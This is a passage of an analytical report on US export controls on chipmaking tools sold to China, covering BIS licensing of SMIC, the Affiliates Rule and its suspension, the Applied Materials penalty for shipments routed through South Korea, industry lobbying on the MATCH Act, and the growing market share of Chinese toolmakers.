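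Toolmakers often design their machines to accept subsystems from several suppliers, which makes substitution easier. Suppose a Chinese etcher uses an American radio-frequency generator to turn gas into the plasma that etches the wafer. If a Japanese generator can supply the required power and frequency, with suitable connections and control signals, the toolmaker installs it, adapts the control software and etches test wafers until the results match. This takes time, but the toolmaker does not have to design a new etcher.

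Light sources are one subsystem with competing suppliers. Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton both supply lasers for ASML's DUV machines, and according to ChinaTalk, China's RSLaser could eventually replace them. Restricting Cymer alone would therefore leave Gigaphoton as a supplier, and restricting both could create a market for a Chinese supplier.

Other parts have no ready substitute. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML has said it would effectively be unable to do business if it lost Zeiss for long. The committee found that Chinese toolmakers lack optics of this quality and have looked for less efficient workarounds.

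McGuire says that allied components have significantly reduced the effect of American controls on Chinese toolmakers, though he gives no sales figures. The broker Bernstein, cited by the Hindustan Times, estimates that these toolmakers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That growth is consistent with McGuire's claim, but subsidies and Chinese-made parts may also explain much of it.

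McGuire wants to close the gap by applying the foreign direct product rule to all Chinese toolmakers, which would cover allied components and put American suppliers on an equal footing with their allied competitors. The Select Committee wants BIS to ask the industry confidentially which components matter most, and to update the list every year. It argues that Chinese toolmakers would then have to develop many more parts themselves. They could probably replace standard parts such as pumps sooner than high-quality optics, which they already struggle to obtain. A wider ban might therefore delay them considerably for a few years but have less effect after that.

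## American licences, unlisted affiliates and the Applied Materials case

American companies also sold tools to restricted Chinese chipmakers, often with their government's permission. BIS licensed many sales to SMIC after putting it on the Entity List, and other Chinese fabs could often buy without a licence until they were listed. American licensing and listing decisions therefore caused part of the gap between what American policymakers wanted and what Chinese fabs received. Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC through South Korea, by contrast, broke the law.

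### Licences for SMIC

Being put on the Entity List can badly damage a company. In 2018 the first Trump administration listed Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker, making it the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American tools this way. According to McGuire, it nearly went out of business.

BIS treated SMIC more leniently when it listed the company in December 2020. The presumption of denial applied only to tools "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nanometres or below, and officials judged applications for all other tools case by case. The presumption did not cover node-agnostic tools, so BIS could approve many machines that SMIC could use for both 28- and 7-nanometre chips.

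The House Select Committee on the CCP published figures on two unnamed toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates.

| Outcome | First toolmaker, January 2021 – December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 – September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 (56%) | 39 (59%) |
| Denied | 22 (11%) | 5 (8%) |
| Returned without action | 32 (16%) | 13 (20%) |
| Pending | 32 (16%) | 9 (14%) |
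| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved more than half of each company's applications. If only approvals and denials count, it approved 149 out of 176, or 85%.

That second figure makes BIS look more lenient than it was, because a company cannot ship while its application is pending. A slow decision can lose the company the sale, just as a denial would. The committee did not say when companies had filed the pending applications, so some may have waited years and others a few weeks.

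Returned applications are harder to interpret. BIS may return an application because the exporter left out information, in which case the exporter still has no permission to ship, or because the item needs no licence, in which case the sale can go ahead. The committee did not separate the two kinds.

The committee's data also did not specify the items licensed or their value, though the committee thought the approved exports were very likely not advanced tools and may have been for older kinds of chip. The number of approvals is a poor guide to the amount of equipment, because the second toolmaker usually named many SMIC affiliates in a single application. Its 39 approvals could therefore have covered more tools than the other company's 110.

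The committee also did not break the figures down by year, so BIS may have approved most applications before October 2022, when the stricter rule on advanced fabs took effect, and few afterwards. The figures are good evidence that listing SMIC did not cut it off from American tools, but they are not evidence that BIS knowingly equipped SMIC's 7-nanometre lines.

Still, the approvals weakened Washington's position with its allies. A Dutch or Japanese official could answer American complaints about sales to SMIC by pointing out that American companies were selling to it too.

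### Buyers that Washington had not yet listed

SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn were already major customers of all five big toolmakers when Washington listed them in December 2024. Two months earlier, the Select Committee's chairman and its senior Democrat had written to the Commerce Department that the three companies appeared to belong to a secret network of fabs working for Huawei.

SwaySure, SiCarrier, PST and PXW all belong to the same Shenzhen city government investment company. Washington listed PXW in December 2022, but for two years afterwards two of its sister companies could still buy equipment without the restrictions that apply to listed firms. SiEn, in Qingdao, has a looser connection. Huawei had at least discussed investing in it directly.

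The committee suspects that Lam Research replaced restricted customers with companies like these. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between its fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion.

The committee compares these two changes directly, but the second total includes the sales in the first. Subtracting the first total from the second gives Lam's sales to companies that Washington listed only later. The dollar amounts below are approximate because they come partly from the committee's percentages.

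| Lam's revenue from China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already on a list | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
| Companies listed later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| All other customers | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Sales to companies that Washington later listed therefore rose by about $2.9 billion, not $2 billion. This increase accounts for all the growth in Lam's revenue from China, since its sales to other customers there hardly changed.

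This doesn't prove that Lam steered its business towards companies it expected to be listed next, and the committee wrote only that Lam "may have" shifted its sales. Newer Chinese fabs were buying from all the toolmakers, and Tokyo Electron's sales to companies that Washington listed later also rose, even though Japanese law gave it no reason to drop customers on American lists.

The group also includes companies that were not substitutes for a listed fab. The Defense Department added the memory maker CXMT to its list in January 2025, so any sales to CXMT before then count towards the $3.3 billion. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT. If Lam was one of the four, ordinary growth in Chinese memory production could explain part of the rise.

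But Lam's increase was far larger than Tokyo Electron's, and some substitution seems likely. The committee objects to a system in which officials have to identify a fab, gather evidence and list it while other companies with the same owner continue to buy. McGuire similarly thinks lists alone cannot keep pace with China's fab construction and complex corporate structures, though he wants Washington to list more affiliates of the country's leading chipmakers.

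### The 50% rule

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025 to address part of this problem. Until then, restrictions on a listed company did not extend to its legally distinct, unlisted subsidiaries, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. A separately incorporated subsidiary was usually legally distinct, but a branch was not.

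The new rule automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. BIS (2025) counted both direct and indirect ownership and added together the stakes of different listed owners.

Suppose one listed chipmaker owns 30% of a Chinese holding company and another owns 20%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions apply to the holding company. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* uses the same percentages. If the holding company owns 60% of a fab, the restrictions also apply to the fab, even though the chipmakers' combined interest in it is only 30% (50% of 60%).

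If the second chipmaker then reduces its stake to 19%, the listed companies own 49% of the holding company, and the restrictions no longer apply automatically to it or to the fab. This is true even if the two chipmakers can still appoint the holding company's whole board, because the rule depends on ownership, not control.

When an affiliate's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to it, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

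The Affiliates Rule would not have solved the problem of SwaySure and PST, because it extends restrictions only from an owner to the companies it owns, and these two are PXW's sister companies. Listing PXW would have left both free to buy, unless Washington had also listed the investment company that owns all three. The rule also does not cover fabs that work closely with Huawei but have no listed shareholder.

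The Select Committee proposed a broader rule, under which any subsidiary or affiliate of a listed Chinese fab would face the same restrictions, with an ownership threshold below 50%. This might cover sister companies, depending on how BIS defined an affiliate. A lower threshold would also make exporters investigate many small shareholdings, which can be difficult because companies in China do not always disclose their owners.

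Either version would restrict American toolmakers far more than allied ones, so it would widen the gap between them unless the Netherlands and Japan took similar steps.

### Suspended in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend it and China agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The one-year suspension, set out in BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), began on 10 November.

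In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on 9 November, extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, though it matches the dates of the truce.

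In early December 2026 the Affiliates Rule was suspended but not repealed. American companies could again treat a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company as unlisted. They still needed a licence if another rule required one, for example because the subsidiary ran an advanced fab.

The deal makes it harder for American officials to criticise allies for being cautious about Chinese retaliation, because the United States itself gave up a control, at least for a time, in return for Chinese concessions on rare earths.

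### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

On 11 February 2026 BIS announced a settlement with Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary over ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) gives a detailed account of the case, based partly on the company's internal emails.

Applied had been building these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sending them directly to customers. A casing and a unit for loading wafers came from Singapore. In spring 2020 the company's trade department began planning a "dual-build" process for customers, including SMIC, that might soon face military restrictions. Workers would start building a machine in Gloucester and finish it in South Korea.

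On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on particular companies without publishing a new rule. The letter required a licence for certain exports to SMIC, including ion implanters. The next day a manager told employees that they needed to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. After BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, Applied needed a licence to send SMIC any item subject to American jurisdiction.

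The first machine reached SMIC by the new route in March 2021. For each order, workers in Gloucester partly built the main sections and shipped them to South Korea, usually with all the parts needed to complete them. Workers there further assembled and tested the equipment, and the subsidiary sent the finished product to China. One section of some machines received no work in South Korea and stayed in storage until shipment.

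Applied's trade department thought a machine became foreign if workers abroad had "substantially transformed" it. The department drew up a checklist that put much of its emphasis on hours of labour. When a shipment to SMIC passed this test, staff overrode an automatic block in the company's compliance system.

But substantial transformation is a test from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the machines were still American because Applied had started building them in the United States for SMIC and had sent nearly all the parts from there. The exemption for goods with no more than 25% controlled American content had once kept ASML's EUV machine outside American export controls, but it did not help Applied because it covers only foreign-made goods.

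| | Number | Value of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed shipments, March 2021 – June 2022 | 54 | $118,450,150 |
| Attempted shipments, November 2020 and July 2022 | 2 | $7,800,000 |
| All violations | 56 | $126,250,150 |
| Penalty | – | $252,500,300 |

TrendForce, citing Reuters, describes 56 illegal shipments to SMIC, but two of these were only attempted. BIS (2026) said the penalty, twice the value of the equipment, was the most the law allows and the second-highest it had ever imposed.

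Applied admitted the conduct and must audit its exports of chipmaking tools to China for 2026 and 2027. BIS imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports but suspended it, and can activate the ban if Applied does not pay the penalty or complete the audits. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company. Applied says that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, closed related investigations without taking action.

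### How the unequal rules contributed

Applied believed that foreign competitors could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC, and it feared losing the customer to them. In late 2020 it asked BIS for licences to keep shipping directly from Gloucester, and while it waited, it went ahead with the South Korean route. In January 2021 a manager warned that several competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately.

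A foreign company selling its own ion implanters to SMIC might have broken no law. A control that applies mainly to American companies therefore gives them a reason to look for ways around it. This does not excuse Applied, which could have waited for the licences or accepted the loss.

BIS might have granted the licences if Applied had waited. The implanters were classified as less sensitive tools, and BIS's policy on SMIC was to review most equipment case by case. However, the recipients included SMIC South, and officials might have been stricter about such an advanced fab.

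The fine was large compared with the sales that led to it but small compared with the SMIC business Applied stood to lose. Applied estimated that losing SMIC's orders for ion implanters would cost it $112–150 million a year. Losing all of SMIC's business would have had a total economic impact of more than $1 billion a year, four times the fine. The settlement also came three and a half years after the last attempted shipment. The suspended export ban may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, since about 90% of Applied's revenue came from abroad.

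Applied also continued to supply SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List. BIS mentioned these sales in its order but did not charge the company over them.

### What a seller has to know

BIS did not have to prove that Applied knew it was breaking the law, so the company's misunderstanding was no defence. Under this standard, called strict liability, a seller that ships to a buyer on the Entity List without a required licence commits a violation even if it made an honest mistake. The same standard applies under the Affiliates Rule, although a seller's lack of knowledge may reduce the penalty, according to Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026).

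The seller's knowledge matters more when the buyer is not on a list. The rule on advanced fabs depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know, so a toolmaker cannot avoid it by ignoring warning signs.

A Chinese customer might describe its fab as a 28-nanometre site but order a tool that only a more advanced production line needs. The seller may not know what the fab will make, but the order gives it a reason to ask. If the seller ships without asking and the fab turns out to be advanced, BIS could argue that the seller had knowledge.

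Similarly, under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer must find out the size of the stake. If it cannot, it may need a licence before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

The Select Committee wants BIS to enforce the knowledge standard more strictly when tools reach China through a middleman in a third country. Toolmakers would then have to ask where a trading company planned to send a machine. This could catch careless sellers, but it would not affect a seller that asked sensible questions and received convincing false answers.

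### The Hua Hong letters

BIS sent toolmakers letters again in April 2026, this time to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Lam, Applied and KLA were believed to be among the recipients, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

The letters covered two sites that American officials thought might make China's most advanced chips. One was Fab 6 in Shanghai, which belongs to Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business. The other, 8a, was probably still under construction. Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process with SiCarrier's help and planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month.

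Fab 6 shows why a letter can be useful. Huali's website described the fab as having 28- and 22-nanometre technology, so a toolmaker could have said it had no reason to think the fab was advanced. Once BIS has sent a letter, the recipient can no longer rely on the website. Sending a letter is also quicker than writing a rule or adding a company to the Entity List.

But a letter binds only the companies that receive it, and outsiders may learn of it only through the press. Reuters noted that Hua Hong might be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese suppliers. McGuire welcomed the letters but said they would have no effect unless they covered everything American toolmakers ship, including from their overseas subsidiaries.

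One of Reuters' sources thought suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. Shares in Lam, KLA and Applied fell 3–6% in a day. But China still provided over a third of Lam's revenue in the September quarter, so the letters did not end its business there.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

The Select Committee says that BIS needs more lawyers, enforcement officers and analysts, better computer systems and more freedom in hiring. That is plausible, because BIS has to judge licence applications, investigate companies and follow changes in China's chip industry. But the committee gave no figures for staffing or processing times, so its report does not show how large the shortage is. The 41 pending SMIC applications could reflect a lack of staff, but officials may also have put off decisions they did not want to make.

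More recent complaints are about BIS's leadership. In July 2026 TechNews, a Taiwanese news site, summarised a Politico report in which former officials described delayed decisions and paralysis at the bureau. They warned that Beijing could obtain thousands of advanced American chips as a result. The White House defended the official in charge and said the anonymous attacks only proved that he was decisive.

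In November BIS (2026) released a rule on remote access to AI chips and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Agencies do not usually announce that others wrote their rules, so the statement suggests that BIS was not leading policy on AI chips then, a problem that more staff would not solve.

The Applied case shows that BIS can investigate a complicated scheme when it has access to the evidence. BIS obtained emails, shipping records and details of the company's compliance system. Learning how a Chinese fab uses a machine would be far harder, because BIS needs Chinese permission to inspect the site.

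### Following the tools after the sale

The Select Committee proposes several ways around that obstacle for tools that American rules still allow companies to sell. Toolmakers would have to sell only to the final user and regularly inspect fabs for restricted production using their tools. Inspections by toolmakers are more practical than sending American officials, since toolmakers' engineers already visit many fabs to repair machines.

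The inspection requirement would also give toolmakers a conflict of interest, because a company that reported a violation could lose a large customer. Chinese law limits what foreign companies may learn about their buyers. If only American companies had to inspect, a fab could avoid inspections by buying from Tokyo Electron, so the requirement would work much better if Japan and the Netherlands adopted it too.

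Exporters would also have to notify BIS of the tools they ship, even when they need no licence. The committee takes the idea from an existing licence exception for certain restricted fabs. BIS could then compare a fab's purchases with what it claims to make. If a small 28-nanometre fab ordered enough etching equipment for the repeated steps of multipatterning, officials could ask why. The notifications would cost companies little, but BIS would need people with technical knowledge to read them.

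The committee's third proposal is to put location trackers in suitable tools. The manufacturer could check where a machine was and tell BIS if it suspected a violation. This would help most when a company buys equipment for an older fab and moves it to an advanced one. Tracking would not reveal that a fab had begun to make 7-nanometre chips with machines that never moved, as appears to be happening at Hua Hong's Fab 6.

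Rewards for whistleblowers could bring in information that a tracker cannot. An engineer inside a fab knows what it makes, and the committee says it wants to reach people in China. But people there would take a serious personal risk by helping the American government, so the rewards may work better for employees of toolmakers and trading companies. Many people at Applied knew about the South Korean route, and a reward might have led one of them to report it sooner. However, the trade department had declared the route legal, and an employee who believed that would have had no reason to report it.

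## What industry executives said about the unequal rules

American chip companies objected within months of the October 2022 controls. Their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the new rules "novel and complex" in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) and pointed out that the United States had introduced them alone.

The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls later in 2023, but the complaints continued. On 17 January 2024 the association sent BIS its *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024). It argued that competitors in Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel could still supply advanced Chinese fabs with any tool not on a control list, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Semiconductor Association*. American companies could neither sell nor service such tools there. The association wanted Washington to persuade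 its allies to control the same items and use the same licensing procedures. Individual American companies sent BIS similar comments.

### What American toolmakers stood to gain

Stricter allied rules would not have won back the customers American companies had lost. If Japan had stopped Tokyo Electron from supplying PXW, the Huawei-linked chipmaker, Lam still could not have sold PXW an etcher without a licence. Lam would have gained only indirectly, because its rival would have had less money for research. Someone in the South Korean industry told Asia Business Daily that the American companies probably wanted looser rules at home but could not openly ask to export more to China. The source was speculating, but looser American rules would certainly have helped the companies more than stricter allied ones.

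In August 2024 Paul Triolo, a consultant at Albright Stonebridge Group, called American toolmakers the "biggest losers" from the controls. He said they had pulled their staff out of Chinese fabs while foreign rivals gained market share, according to Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War*. Some American toolmakers expected to be out of the Chinese market in ten years and to face Chinese competitors everywhere else.

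American firms' revenue from China was still growing at the time, but companies told CSIS that sales would have been much higher if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing American equipment out of their production lines (*China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*). Equal rules would not solve that problem, because a chipmaker that avoids American suppliers for fear of the next restriction has no reason to come back when Japan adopts the same restriction.

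American firms also used gaps in the rules. In 2020, when an analyst asked about a new Commerce Department rule, KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said it would affect the tools KLA made in California and mentioned that the company also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Gregory Allen of CSIS calculated that the three big American toolmakers' equipment sales in China rose from about 1.1 times the value of direct American exports of such equipment in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that much of the shift away from direct exports began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States.

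### Replies to the congressional investigation

The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to the five toolmakers on 7 November 2024 to ask for their sales figures. None had immediate comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Select Committee Asks Major Chip Equipment Firms About China Sales*, though all five later cooperated.

Each company told the House Select Committee on the CCP either that it fully complied with export controls or that it had sufficient procedures for doing so. The second assurance is weaker because staff can override a compliance system, as they did at Applied Materials when it shipped ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea. The committee did not investigate compliance or report which company gave which answer.

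When the committee published its report in October 2025, ASML and KLA declined to comment to Reuters, and Applied and Lam did not respond. Only Mark Dougherty, the head of Tokyo Electron's American unit, gave an interview. TRT Balkan's *US lawmakers call for broader bans on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) reports that he welcomed more coordination between the American and Japanese governments and said Washington had not yet achieved the outcome it wanted.

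Dougherty described what Washington wanted but did not say that Tokyo Electron wanted it. His company had more to lose from equal rules than any American firm, since it could still sell to fabs that Lam and Applied could not supply. But coordination would give the Japanese government a say in the rules, and Tokyo Electron would probably prefer that to an American rule imposed on its machines.

### Who lobbied on the MATCH Act

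The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, divided the American chip industry. Micron, the only large American maker of memory chips, was a key force behind the bill, according to sources cited in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026). It wanted tighter controls on the tools Chinese memory makers buy, and told lawmakers that China might otherwise dominate memory production. Micron would benefit if its Chinese rivals CXMT and YMTC could not expand. Its larger South Korean competitors, Samsung and SK Hynix, might benefit even more, although new rules could affect their memory fabs in China.

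Lam, Applied, KLA and Tokyo Electron also lobbied, but for relief. The first version of the bill went well beyond making allied rules match American ones and added new restrictions for everyone. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April 2026 that this version had alarmed manufacturers in the United States and abroad. It would have banned sales to all of China of cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. Lam and Tokyo Electron both make these tools, so the ban would have applied equally to both, and both would have lost sales.

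Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, removed that ban in a revised draft. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change somewhat cosmetic, since existing controls already kept Chinese chipmakers from getting the tools. Another change probably mattered more to ASML and Tokyo Electron, which would still need licences to service machines at the fabs covered by the bill but would no longer face a policy of refusal.

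The revised draft kept the country-wide ban on immersion lithography machines. No American company makes these, but American toolmakers still have a reason to oppose the ban. Castellano, in *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*, estimates that a 28-nanometre fab processing 50,000 wafers a month needs 10 immersion machines, 125 etchers and 200 deposition tools. If a Chinese company cannot get the immersion machines, it will not build the fab, and Lam and Applied will lose orders for etchers and deposition tools.

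Public records reveal little about what each company asked for. A disclosure published by Quiver Quantitative (2026) lists the MATCH Act among the subjects on which Applied lobbied in the first quarter of 2026, but does not give the company's position. Applied spent $760,000 that quarter on all its federal lobbying, including on taxes, tariffs and immigration. In 2025 it spent $3.34 million, an average of $835,000 a quarter and four times its 2018 total, according to Applied Materials (2026). The bill therefore does not seem to have raised the company's lobbying spending, at least before April.

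### Whether lost Chinese sales would reappear elsewhere

Executives had earlier told investors that they could do without much of their Chinese business. When asked in October 2022, shortly after the first broad American controls, whether they made him worry about investment in Chinese fabs, Wallace said it "doesn't matter that much", because customers who decided not to build in China would build elsewhere. In November Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that shutting China out of all growth might cause "a temporary hiccup" but would not much change ASML's outlook for 2030. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts in July 2024 that the company based its forecasts on world demand for wafers and had no separate assumption for China.

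The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes Wennink and Wallace as evidence that toolmakers do not need China for long-term growth. But both men were speaking to worried investors and had reason to reassure them. Wallace was also talking about customers who can choose where to build. A South Korean memory maker can put its next fab in another country, but a Chinese state-owned chipmaker is unlikely to. Chinese state-ownedchipmakers provide most of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue. If they could not expand, demand for tools would recover only once chipmakers elsewhere expanded to make the chips they would have made.

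This is more likely to happen with advanced chips than with older ones. Allen found that controls had moved purchases of advanced tools to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Companies outside China were wary of building fabs for older chips because they feared Chinese overproduction would drive prices down. A ban that stopped China's expansion would reduce that fear, but perhaps not quickly.

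ASML's recent results fit Wennink's prediction. Its total sales are on course to grow by more than half between 2024 and 2026, even though China's share has fallen. These results do not confirm the prediction, because ASML might have sold even more if China had also bought freely.

### ASML's warning about Chinese rivals

In May 2026 Christophe Fouquet, who succeeded Wennink at ASML, made a different argument. He told Reuters in Antwerp that further restrictions would push China to develop competing tools faster. He compared China to a person left in a desert without food, who would soon learn to grow a garden, according to Global Times' *ASML chief warns tighter China restrictions would speed rival tools*. He asked for "more consistent rules" and said that the machines ASML sold to China used technology from 2015. The date is about right, but Chinese fabs make 7-nanometre chips with machines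 of this kind.

Fouquet told the Financial Times that governments could have legitimate security reasons to restrict some technology, but that restricting too much would make Chinese companies desperate, according to Berliner Zeitung's *USA sperren ASML-Technologie für China*. He also said that the Dutch government made its own decisions about exports to China.

On 14 October 2026, after ASML published its quarterly results, Dassen told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. He conceded that limits on immersion technology "might slow down China" but said they would not stop it, The Vanguard USA reported.

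Fouquet sounded much less worried when he spoke to investors that day. He told them that major competition from China was still unlikely and people had been discussing the possibility for 25 years. He said losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation", but they would still have a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*, 2026).

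The two messages are compatible, since a ban could speed up Chinese work on lithography and still leave it many years behind. But Fouquet's answer to investors weakens the case against the ban. If a serious Chinese rival is unlikely even with the ban in place, the ban could hold back Chinese fabs for a long time before ASML faced new competition as a result.

ASML has a commercial interest in the outcome, because about a fifth of its sales are at stake. It also warned in its annual report for 2025 that countermeasures by countries affected by export controls could leave it with "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities", as Zhang noted in The Epoch Times. But a successful Chinese competitor would hurt ASML more than anyone else, so its concern may well be genuine.

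John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, thinks continued sales carry the same danger. He told the Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market, IO+ reported. If he is right, continued sales can only delay ASML's loss of its Chinese business.

### Chinese toolmakers' market share

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly, mostly in China. The estimates below come from several sources that define the market differently, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

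| Year | Share of the Chinese market | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6% | 1.3% |
| 2021 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 9.6–15% | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 21–35% | 6.5% |

The figures for 2020 come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, and those for 2023 come from CSIS. The world shares for the other years come from Castellano. The highest estimates for China in 2024 and 2025 come from the newer CSIS article. The 10% for 2021 and the 21% for 2025 are industry figures that cover only wafer-processing tools.

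The high estimates for China are hard to reconcile with Castellano's figures for the world. The world market was about $117 billion in 2024, so a 5.6% share would be about $6.6 billion. Even if Chinese toolmakers sold all of that at home, it would have been only about 13% of the Chinese market that year, not 25%. Castellano may have left out companies that do not publish accounts, such as SiCarrier. His percentages may also be unreliable, because he puts the world market at $41.4 billion in 2025, less than half of what the five big toolmakers alone sold the year before. But all the estimates agree on the direction of change.

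Progress varies a great deal between types of tool:

| Type of tool | Position of Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | About 40% of the Chinese market in 2025 |
| Furnaces that oxidise wafers or add impurities | Naura reportedly supplies 60% of those used in SMIC's 28-nanometre production |
| Cleaning and polishing | Gaining share in China, but without a published figure |
| Immersion lithography | No machine confirmed in volume production by April 2026 |
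| EUV lithography | A reported prototype |

### Whether the controls caused the growth

China wanted its own toolmakers years before the United States began its modern controls on chip technology. A state roadmap from 2015 called for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nanometre production by 2020, and 30% for 20–14 nanometre production by 2025. It set 2030 as the deadline for EUV machines. The American controls began in April 2018, with restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE.

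China missed the roadmap's 2025 deadline for immersion machines. Chinese toolmakers had 35% of their home market in 2025, but this does not show that China met the 30% target, which was for 20–14 nanometre equipment. The newer CSIS article suggests that China beat the target, though it also says the gains were probably in tools for older chips.

In a November 2024 CSIS paper, Allen found no simple relationship between export controls and Chinese progress. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, even though the United States never restricted that equipment. Naura is a leading Chinese maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips. Allen thinks China has done better in solar mainly because chipmaking tools are far more complex. He also cites a Bernstein analysis, which found that a technology's difficulty predicted Chinese progress better than export controls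 did. Lithography fits this pattern, since it is the hardest chipmaking technology to master and the one in which Chinese companies are furthest behind.

Controls on one tool can also affect the market for others. YMTC began a campaign to replace American suppliers in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, in response to what had happened to ZTE and what might happen next. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this full-time. Some sales of Chinese etchers may therefore result from controls that never covered etchers, and comparing restricted tools with unrestricted ones would not reveal this.

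Allen found that the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had rapidly increased their research spending since 2015, both before and after the controls, but that growth had slowed since 2021. One explanation he offers is that the early controls made China more eager to build its own tools but left foreign help available, while the later ones cut off much of that help. Another is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines, which reduced demand for Chinese ones.

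The sharpest rise in market share came after Allen's data end. In the newer CSIS article, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell attribute it largely to the controls. They argue that China had spent heavily on its toolmakers since 2014, but that its chipmakers did not want the Chinese tools until the controls made foreign supplies look unreliable.

Some of the rise would have happened anyway as Chinese companies used up their stockpiles and ordered fewer foreign machines. But this cannot explain all of it, because Castellano estimates that Chinese toolmakers' revenue grew by 30.5% in 2025, when the Chinese market as a whole hardly grew. The government's reported requirement that chipmakers buy half of their new equipment at home must have helped. That cause is not entirely separate from foreign restrictions, since fear of them was one reason for such a policy.

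It is therefore likely that the controls led Chinese fabs to buy more Chinese tools. Nobody has a good estimate of how many more.

### Money, customers and a wider ban

The House Select Committee on the CCP doubts that stricter controls would make China try much harder. China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and the committee thinks Chinese toolmakers may already have as much capital as they can use. SiCarrier, the toolmaker linked to Huawei, recently raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary.

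But if Shivakumar and his co-authors are right, Chinese toolmakers were short of customers more than money. Their market share stayed low through a long period of generous funding, which supports this view. Engineers improve a tool by watching it run in a busy fab and fixing what goes wrong. If foreign tools were banned, fabs that had previously refused to risk using Chinese ones would become customers.

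The committee accepts that toolmakers need customers but draws the opposite conclusion. Under narrow controls, a Chinese fab can try out one domestic tool while using reliable foreign machines for everything else, so Chinese toolmakers can replace foreign equipment one type at a time. A broad ban would force them to replace all of it at once, and China would build fewer new fabs where they could test their tools.

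The argument is somewhat persuasive for immersion lithography. If a ban prevents a Chinese company from getting the 10 immersion machines it needs for a new 28-nanometre fab, Naura and AMEC lose the chance to sell it some of the fab's 125 etchers. The ban might speed up Chinese work on lithography, as Dassen says, while slowing the growth of Chinese companies that make other tools. But the effect would be delayed because some Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled immersion machines.

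### Faster substitution and successful substitution

A fab can quickly replace foreign tools with domestic ones that don't work as well. Market share measures only what fabs buy, and the Chinese government has reportedly told companies to choose domestic equipment even when it is less advanced. If a Chinese etcher works more slowly or ruins more chips than one from Lam, buying it raises the Chinese toolmaker's market share but lowers the fab's output.

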